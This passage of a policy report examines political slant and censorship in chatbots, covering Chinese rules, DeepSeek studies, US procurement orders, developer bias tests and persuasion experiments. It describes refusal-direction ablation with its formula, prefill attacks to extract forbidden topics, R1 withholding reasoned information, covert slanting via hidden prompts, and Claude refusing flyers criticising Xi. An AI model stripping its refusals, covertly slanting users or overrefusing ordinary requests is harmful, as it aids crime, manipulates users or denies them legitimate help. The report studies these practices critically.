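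Fine-tuning the model on approved answers, much as Rozado did with RightWingGPT, is more precise. The standard lets staff check a sample from each batch of ordinary training examples, but it requires at least one reviewer to approve every safety example. The approved answer may be an apology, which teaches the model to refuse, or an official account of the subject.

Other controls work outside the model. Software can check a user's message against the keyword list, or pass it to a classifier, before the message reaches the model. The standard also tells companies to suspend service for users who keep entering forbidden content.

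Chatbots display an answer as they generate it, so an output filter can check the unfinished text. As the answer grows, a classifier repeatedly scores the risk of the text so far. If the score passes a chosen limit, the app deletes the answer from the screen and shows a stock message. Users can read part of the answer before it disappears because a sentence may look harmless until the next one gives it a forbidden meaning.

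### DeepSeek with and without its app

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so researchers can run a model without the service DeepSeek has built around it. This lets them distinguish controls in the model itself from those added by the service.

In January 2025 Zeyi Yang of Wired asked DeepSeek's app, which was running the company's R1 model, how the authorities had treated Chinese journalists who report on sensitive subjects. The app displayed a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention, then erased it and suggested talking about maths, coding and logic instead. R1 could evidently write the answer, so a separate filter must have removed it. Someone who downloads R1, or uses it through another company's servers, does not get that filter.

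But part of the censorship is in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) calls this "local censorship". It reports that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 1,344 (13.4%) of 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor. Most of V3's outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, since the researchers chose the prompts because R1 tends to censor them. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of R1's censorship came from its later training.

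Researchers can also look for suppression in DeepSeek's R1 by comparing its final answers with the reasoning it writes out first. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for 646 politically sensitive prompts. Material about government accountability or public protest often appeared in the reasoning, but the answer left it out or reworded it, so the model had the information and had learned not to pass it on.

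The standard helps explain why a company would build political controls into the model instead of relying on a filter. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before other software processes it, so a company that put an uncensored model behind a strict filter could fail. As a result, people who download a Chinese model to avoid the company's app still get some of the censorship.

### Refusals, omissions and falsehoods

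In the most careful comparison of Chinese and foreign models, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations per model. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were 2025 versions.

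When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded the refusals.

The results for accuracy were less uniform. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did no worse than the American models. BaiChuan may have made few mistakes partly because it refused many of the difficult questions.

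The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. An answer about internet censorship, for example, described lawful management of the internet and a "clean space" without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. The rest were made up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

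The first two forms resemble official statements, so they are fairly good evidence of training on approved answers. The third is weaker evidence, because language models often produce false biographies of people who rarely appear in their training text. A censor would have little reason to want Liu remembered as a Japanese weapons expert, so the error looks more like the result of a gap in that text.

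Pan and Xu used the models' APIs, so their figures leave out some of what customers encounter. When they tried the chatbots by hand, they found that a service could also delete an entire conversation, and they say it might suspend accounts.

### Censored text or censoring companies?

Learning from censored text is probably not the main reason the Chinese models refuse more often than the American ones. The Chinese government has censored Chinese text for decades, so if that were the main reason, each model should refuse much less often in English. All the models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

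Pan and Xu also examined 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or look up. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models shrank. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese models are just less capable, or that Chinese customers want something different. It is weaker evidence against an effect from training on censored text, because censors have removed material on sensitive subjects but not on harmless ones.

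The timing is also consistent with regulation as the cause. The tested version of ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu state that their study does not prove that regulation caused the censorship. DeepSeek's reasoning partly addresses this, because when a model mentions a protest in its reasoning but omits it from its answer, missing training text cannot explain the omission.

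Training text does affect the tone of answers, however, including those of American models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this effect, and *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the main figures. The researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and focused on the political ones. American models could complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated news between 3% and nearly 10% of the time, a sign that they had been trained on such material. Newer models complete the phrases substantially more often.

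To test whether news scripted by the Chinese government makes a model favor Beijing, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which had seen little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of that news. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original called the country an autocracy.

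Researchers could not retrain the closed American models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

GPT-4o appears in both studies. It never refused Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, but its Chinese answers were usually more favourable to the government than its English ones. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so OpenAI has no need to satisfy Chinese regulators, and the favourable tone probably came from the training text. Chinese officials had deliberately slanted some of that text, but they were writing for Chinese readers, and Osmonbekov notes that the research shows no deliberate attempt to influence American models. Because a model can pick up a favourable tone this way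 without its developer intending it, frequent refusals are better evidence of regulation.

### Removing the slant from open models

R1's licence lets anyone modify the model. In February 2025 Perplexity, which also supplies Truth Social's search technology, released a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to its announcement, experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity built a classifier to find users' questions on these subjects and collected about 40,000, in several languages, from users who had agreed to let it train on them. It then trained R1 on factual answers that included reasoning steps.

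One of Perplexity's examples was a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, the American chip company. The original R1 recited the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed supply chains and the risk of conflict. On Perplexity's test of more than 1,000 questions, the new model no longer avoided the sensitive subjects. It also did about as well as R1 in maths and reasoning. Perplexity chose the subjects for both the training and the test, so the test provides little evidence about subjects that its experts missed.

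Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such subjects in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They wrote the opening words of a model's answer so that it would go on to list subjects it should avoid, then used each list to search for more. A 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 largely avoided refusals in line with the Chinese government's position, but they came back in a quantised copy, in which each weight is rounded to save memory. Retraining may have changed the relevant weights so little that rounding undid part of the change. Many people run open models in quantised form, so a developer should test the copy that customers will use.

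There is also a method that needs no new answers. Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a model's activations shift in much the same direction whenever it is about to refuse. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, a developer can replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

which removes the part of h that points along u. With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), for instance, the result is (0, 4). The model then loses much of its ability to refuse, including when someone asks for help with a crime. The method also cannot supply facts that the model never learned, and it does not target an official account that the model has learned to give as an ordinary answer. For slant of that kind, retraining on better answers is more promising.

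### Why companies comply

The Interim Measures refer violations to other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law took effect on 1 January 2026. They include state support for AI research and higher fines for security failures, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Jiang reports that companies that fail to stop prohibited information face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), or 2 million to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. The individuals responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan.

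The largest fine, about $1.4 million, is small for a company like Alibaba, but the authorities can also close a service or revoke a business licence. A company cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public until it completes its filing. Foreign companies must file too. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 that extends its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

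*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-made chatbot characters before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July. Those rules are not mainly about politics, and neither is much of the recent enforcement, which *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes largely to requirements to label AI-generated content. Still, the withdrawals show that large companies sometimes give up a product before a deadline to avoid trouble, without waiting for a fine.

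The owner in the earlier model had to limit his slant because users would leave. Chinese companies face less of this risk because their approved rivals work under the same restrictions and the government blocks ChatGPT. A company may still gain users if its chatbot refuses fewer questions than its rivals' while staying within the rules.

### Chinese models abroad

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, but the weights of an open model are the same everywhere. A foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese open model may pass on its censorship without knowing, which is one reason the American government asks its AI vendors to disclose changes made for foreign rules. Developers can, however, make separate versions for separate markets. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models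 describe 3,991 political figures and judged how positively each model portrayed them. They found a division between Chinese models for domestic users and those for international users.

The controls can also affect questions that do not seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes a more serious case, about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province. DeepSeek supported suppressing protests by parents, and justified limits on press coverage as a way "to prevent the spread of false information that may cause unnecessary social panic". A health official abroad who asked how to handle a similar scandal could get the same advice with no indication of its source. DeepSeek's left-leaning answers on American issues, by contrast, have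 no obvious connection with Chinese law.

American models sometimes apply foreign speech restrictions that do not bind them. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a test of ten models, nearly all American. Researchers in Australia asked the models for flyers and poems criticising political leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so a model can be useful to customers around the world without this caution.

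Thai and Cambodian laws that make insulting the monarch a crime came up most clearly. Such restrictions appeared in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in nearly all its refusals about the two countries. These laws forbid certain statements, whoever makes them, but they do not set a pass rate for chatbots or require a company to prove before release that its model will comply.

Similarly, Russia's criminal code has since March 2022 punished spreading knowingly false information about the armed forces and repeatedly "discrediting" them. This gives Russian companies a reason to keep their chatbots from discussing the war. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very many questions about political figures when asked in Russian, and seemed to use prewritten refusals. Prewritten refusals suggest that someone decided in advance what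 the chatbots should avoid, but they don't show whether the reason was a law, an official's request or the company's own caution.

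## The US federal purchasing rule: a buyer that forbids deliberate slant

The US government has set political limits only for the language models it buys, whereas the Chinese government sets them for every public chatbot. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order directs federal agencies, so it affects AI companies only through their contracts with those agencies. Trump argues in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

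### Two principles and an exception

Agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs) built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs".

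The ban has an exception for judgements "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A chatbot can still make the conservative case against a carbon tax if a user asks for it, and a developer can build in a viewpoint if users can easily see it. The ban is therefore narrower than this report's definition of deliberate slant, which also covers disclosed slant.

It is less clear how the order applies to a lean that a model inherits from its training text. A model that leans left for this reason is arguably not a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", even if nobody encoded a judgement in it. But the word "manipulate" suggests intent, and the explicit rule for developers bans only intentional acts.

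The order is also unclear about who has to see a disclosed judgement. The exception refers to the end user, but another passage directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A vendor could therefore show its prompt to a purchasing official but not to the people who use the chatbot, such as a member of the public asking an agency about benefits.

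### What vendors have to disclose

On 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on how to apply the order. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI".

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

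- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

This list does not include the system prompt, so an agency that asks only for the minimum could buy a chatbot with a hidden political instruction and never receive a document that reveals it.

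An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, for instance because the public will use the chatbot. These enhanced disclosures cover system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. They also cover anything a reseller has added to another company's model, such as fine-tuning or extra filters. The memo advises agencies not to demand model weights and acknowledges that a reseller can disclose only what the original developer is willing to share.

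If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, meaning the vendor failed to deliver what it promised. To make this possible, the memo tells agencies to write the requirements into contracts as conditions of eligibility and payment. Under the order, the vendor must also pay to remove the model, but only after it has had a reasonable time to fix the problem, so a single biased answer should not end a contract.

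Agencies had to include the requirements in new contracts immediately. They also had to add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. Models that an agency gets under a free open-source licence do not need the contract terms, but agencies should still check them before use. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, while the order has no expiry date.

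### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing officials, came out on 8 May, almost two months after the deadline. It includes a ready-made contract clause that is stricter than the order. The contractor's system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint, even unintentionally, unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective.

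The contractor has to test for bias, repeat the checks every year and give the department summaries on request. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense. If it misses the deadline, it can lose payment, have functions suspended, receive a bad mark on its record or lose the contract. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level.

Its reach is also limited because the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department had not worked out how to apply the principles to research, so many of the government's most sophisticated AI users are not covered yet.

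### Three versions of one GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other agencies buy, so its wording can affect far more purchases than one department's. It published the first draft of the rule, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and revised it twice. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe the June version, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final one.

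| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | Ensure both principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective |
| DEI named as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on encoding partisan judgements | Yes, with no exception for users' requests | Yes, with a list of methods such as fine-tuning and system prompts | Removed |
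| Government's own tests | Any time; no duty to reveal the questions | Any time; must reveal them if it acts against the contractor | Allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Contractor's cost if terminated | Reasonable cost of removal | Capped at a share of the contract's value | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

GSA named the main methods of producing deliberate slant in June, received more than 75 comments, and then dropped its ban on such slant altogether. One industry group argued that a contractor who supplies another company's model generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). This is a reasonable objection to a duty to "ensure" neutrality, since a reseller usually cannot inspect the training data, but a weaker one to a ban on intentional slant, because a reseller knows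 whether it wrote a political instruction itself.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". She said the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the order still binds agencies, so an agency that buys through GSA may have to add its own neutrality terms.

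Some of the earlier approach remains. The government can still ask for documents related to the principles and suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report any change that materially increases bias, and they have seven days to do so. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and fears officials could use the phrase to reject vendors they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but would have less room to do so than under the drafts.

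### The military, and enforcement so far

The exemption for national security systems has not kept politics out of military purchasing. In January 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, published an AI strategy that bars it from using models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers (Defense One, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also gave officials 90 days to make tests of objectivity a main criterion for buying models, according to the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. The institute, a free-market think tank, says objectivity is far harder to define and measure than the directive suggests, for example when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

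There seem to be no public reports of an agency withholding payment from a vendor, or ending its contract, for violating the principles. This is weak evidence that vendors comply, because the contract clauses are new. The Energy Department's dates from the spring, and GSA's took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor that changed its model after a private notice would also not appear in public reports.

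Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the government broke publicly with Anthropic shortly before GSA released its March draft. They disagreed about which military uses Anthropic would permit, not about its chatbot's political lean. The break still showed other vendors that the administration was willing to give up a leading supplier.

### One question, three vendors

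Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. Three vendors have offered the agency a product.

The first vendor's model gives arguments for the increase. It learned this position from its training text, and nobody at the company chose it. The second vendor uses a system prompt, hidden from users, that instructs its model to give the conservative answer to every policy question, so the model gives arguments against the increase. The third vendor's chatbot presents both cases, but has a button marked "conservative view" that produces only the case against.

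| Product | Executive order | Energy Department clause | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited left lean | Probably allowed, since nobody encoded it on purpose | Forbidden if systematic | No ban, but the government may test for it and suspend the model |
| Hidden conservative prompt | Forbidden | Forbidden | No explicit ban; may breach the duty on factual answers |
| Labelled conservative mode | Allowed | Allowed, because the user asks for it | No ban, and the content is not "unsolicited" |

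The second vendor could try to comply by publishing the prompt. This might be enough under the order if users can readily find the prompt, but it would not be enough under the Energy Department's clause, because a user who knows about a slant has still not requested it. GSA's March draft would have been the strictest for the third vendor, since it banned intentional partisan judgements with no exception for those a user requests.

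Under the order alone, the first and second vendors face very different consequences for answers that may be equally one-sided, because the rule is about intent. An agency that sees only the answers cannot tell the two products apart, so it has to ask for the system prompt and trust that the vendor supplies the real one. The Energy Department avoids this problem by judging behaviour, but this means asking companies to remove a lean they did not choose and may not know how to remove completely.

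A common bias test could also miss the second vendor's slant. The budget office suggests "prompt pairs", in which a tester makes the same request from opposite political sides and compares the answers. A model with the hidden prompt might write equally good essays for and against the minimum wage on request. Its slant would appear only when the user expressed no preference, so an agency also needs to ask neutral questions.

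### Is the rule itself partisan?

Supporters of the order can point out that the ban on intentional judgements applies to both sides. A hidden instruction to argue for lower taxes violates it as clearly as one to argue for higher taxes. The order also tells the budget office to give vendors latitude and to accept disclosure as a form of compliance. In China, by contrast, the state supplies the positions that a model must not contradict.

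Critics can point to the order's opening section, which names only one ideology. It calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and says it includes critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order's three examples of biased AI are all complaints about progressive excess. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope, evidently the Gemini episode of 2024. In another, a model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements, and in the third, a chatbot put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear apocalypse. The first two are about images, although the order's binding requirements cover only models that write text.

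The list could affect ordinary answers. Social scientists study unconscious bias and systemic racism, but disagree about how to measure them and how much they explain. A truthful answer to a question about discrimination in hiring would describe that research. An official who relied on the order's list could treat that answer as ideological, and a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject. Avoiding it would conflict with the order's truth-seeking requirement.

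The criticism of the order's description of the problem is strong, but the case against its ban is weaker. Later texts have also moved away from the order's list. The budget office dropped the reference to DEI, and GSA did the same after its first draft. But agencies act under the order, so an administration that wanted to enforce the neutrality rule against only one side could cite the order's wording. A future Democratic administration could also write a different list and keep the rest of the order.

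The truth-seeking requirement is hard to apply mainly because the memo names no standard or independent body to decide whether an answer is accurate when a vendor and an agency disagree. The legal publication Lawfare raises another objection, that language models have no way to determine whether something is factual and only reflect patterns in their training data. This is too strong for chatbots that can look up sources and check calculations.

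### Can a buyer push everyone's chatbot to the right?

A government that buys from the largest AI companies could influence the products that everyone else uses. Whether it does depends partly on whether a company can afford to keep a separate version for the government. Let G be the value of federal business to the company, S the cost of a separate version, and L what the company loses if it changes its model for all users. The two ways of complying are worth

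G − S (separate version) and G − L (one changed model).

The company changes everyone's model only if L is smaller than both S and G. If G = 10, S = 2 and a move to the right would drive away users worth 5 (L = 5), the company earns 8 from a separate version and 5 from a single changed model, so it leaves the public model as it is. If the change instead makes answers more balanced and attracts users worth 1 (L = −1), the single model earns 11, so the company changes it for everyone.

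The second case is plausible because Democrats and Republicans in Hall's survey both liked neutral answers best. On this reasoning, federal purchasing is more likely to move public chatbots towards the middle than to the right. A separate version for the government would cost little if it needed only a new system prompt, but retraining would be expensive. GSA's March draft provided for testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a separate configuration could have been enough to comply.

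The model leaves out reasons to please the government that are unrelated to a particular contract, such as hope for favourable regulation or fear of retaliation. These would raise G. Immediate revenue cannot be the only attraction, since in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for one dollar for the first year, presumably hoping to win future contracts.

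There is little sign so far that the order has moved public chatbots to the right. Brookings found no general rightward shift in its 2025 tests. But it was too early to detect much, because the tests ran at most a few months after the order and before the budget office had told agencies what to require.

Later tests, from 2026, support the same conclusion. OpenAI's models still leaned left in the Washington Post's test in June and in Convovo's forced-choice test in October, so any government pressure on OpenAI had not produced a conservative model. Grok did move to the right, but xAI began those changes before the order, after Musk's own complaints.

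None of these tests repeated the same questions before and after the order, so a small shift could have gone undetected. They also used public products and APIs, not the versions that agencies buy, so they would not detect a rightward push confined to government chatbots. Such a push would matter to people who ask those chatbots about taxes, benefits or their legal rights.

### The developers' own tests

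AI companies began promising political balance before the order. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it blamed the leading models' left lean on the training data available on the internet. It said the new model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social subjects, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as its predecessor and about as often as Grok, though the comparison with Grok doesn't show that either model is neutral.

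*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, describes its test of about 500 questions on 100 subjects. The questions on each subject range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. A model then grades the chatbot's answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, inflaming that view, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias on this measure than earlier ones. Bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and strongly worded liberal questions reduced objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

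OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. This is less reassuring than it looks because most people do not ask ChatGPT about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic published its method in November 2025, in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 subjects. Each pair asked for much the same thing from opposite sides. One request might ask why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other why the Republican approach is. A grading model checked whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged the opposing view.

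| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own models, which makes the result somewhat more credible. But the company chose the questions and the definition of fairness, and used one of its own Claude models as the grader. Grok 4's high score also shows the limits of testing with paired requests, since xAI's changes in 2025 had led Grok to favour one side on several subjects when users hadn't named a side.

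The companies' tests measure different things, so an agency cannot compare the results to choose the most neutral model. For example, Meta presented Llama 4 as a clear improvement, but it came last by a wide margin in Anthropic's comparison. Both findings can be true, because Meta measured refusals and strong leanings while Anthropic measured equal treatment of paired requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic released the two later publications within four months of the order, but the order may not have prompted them. Meta had made similar promises before the order, and all three companies had a commercial reason to answer customers who thought their chatbots were biased.

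### Neutrality as a matter of degree

A more basic objection is that nobody can deliver the neutrality the order demands. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that people disagree about what counts as neutral, and that developers cannot avoid choices about data, training and design that affect the answers. Even choosing which views to include is political. If a chatbot gives equal space to two parties' positions on immigration, it leaves out the views of everyone who agrees with neither. Equal space also misleads users when one claim is well supported and the other is false.

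Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. A chatbot can refuse to take a position, present several reasonable views, or tell users that its answer has a slant. Developers can also publish how they built the system. Across the market, several models with different leanings could together offer more balance than any one of them.

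Every method has a drawback. Refusing is easy to apply evenly but leaves people without help. Presenting several views takes more space than the Washington Post's 30-word limit allowed. A disclosure helps only if people read it. A varied market does little for someone who uses only one chatbot, or for a federal employee whose agency has chosen the chatbot.

If neutrality comes in degrees, every model will fail some test of it, so a contract that requires vendors to "ensure" neutrality would let an official choose which vendor's failure to punish. Requiring "reasonable efforts" allows for degrees but is harder to enforce. An agency could reduce both problems by publishing its questions in advance and setting the same threshold for every vendor, much as the Chinese standard does for refusals, but with the aim of balance. Vendors might then train their models to pass the published questions,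 so the agency would also need to keep some secret.

Hall would let users choose a political viewpoint. His prototype gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of viewpoints, so the company does not have to find one that satisfies everyone. The design also fits the order's exception, because the user prompts the slant and can see its label. Someone who distrusts the "neutral" answer can compare it with a conservative or progressive one and judge what it left out.

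The company would still choose the first answer and the menu's options, and many users may never open the menu. Those who do might always pick their own side, which is the sorting Rozado predicted. But a user who has to select a viewpoint at least knows there are others, while someone receiving a hidden slant may not.

Labels also would not excuse falsehoods in a chatbot the government buys, because truth-seeking is a separate principle. The Energy Department's clause requires factual, well-grounded answers whatever perspective the user selects. A conservative mode could argue for lower taxes or stricter border controls, but it could not tell a federal employee that the 2020 election was rigged, a claim Gab wrote into Arya's instructions.

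## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks: what slant does to users

People who build slanted chatbots and people who write rules against them both assume that slant changes what users think. Most tests of this have lasted only minutes. In some, people used a model with a hidden slant, and in others a chatbot openly tried to persuade them. Both moved opinions, sometimes a long way. In a 2026 test, people used a chatbot for whatever they liked for eight weeks while it argued covertly. Their opinions moved only about a tenth as far as opinions did after one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

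### Hidden slant in short experiments

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers used a hidden prompt to make it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

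Paid participants can save time by accepting suggestions, so their posts might not reflect what they thought. But these participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant still had an effect on people who spent four to six minutes on the task. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the group with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced.

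In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without saying that it might be slanted. In the first task, participants used the model to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On subjects that conservatives usually support, the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats with the conservative model as for Democrats with the neutral one (regression coefficient 0.98; e^0.98 = 2.7). On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved members of both parties, but the liberal model had no detectable effect, possibly because the neutral model also moved people in the liberal direction.

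In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model. Democrats with the conservative model cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal model raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. These figures are rough, because each combination of party and model had only about 50 people. The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget.

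### Chatbots that openly argue for a side

Two large studies from 2025 tested how far a chatbot can move people's opinions when its only task is to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, and told the model which side to argue. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

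In the version of their paper accepted by Science, Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was more persuasive than a fixed text. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model added another 3.6. Information seems to matter most. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can". Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the basic prompt, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

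Many of the extra claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But telling a model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect on their views remained.

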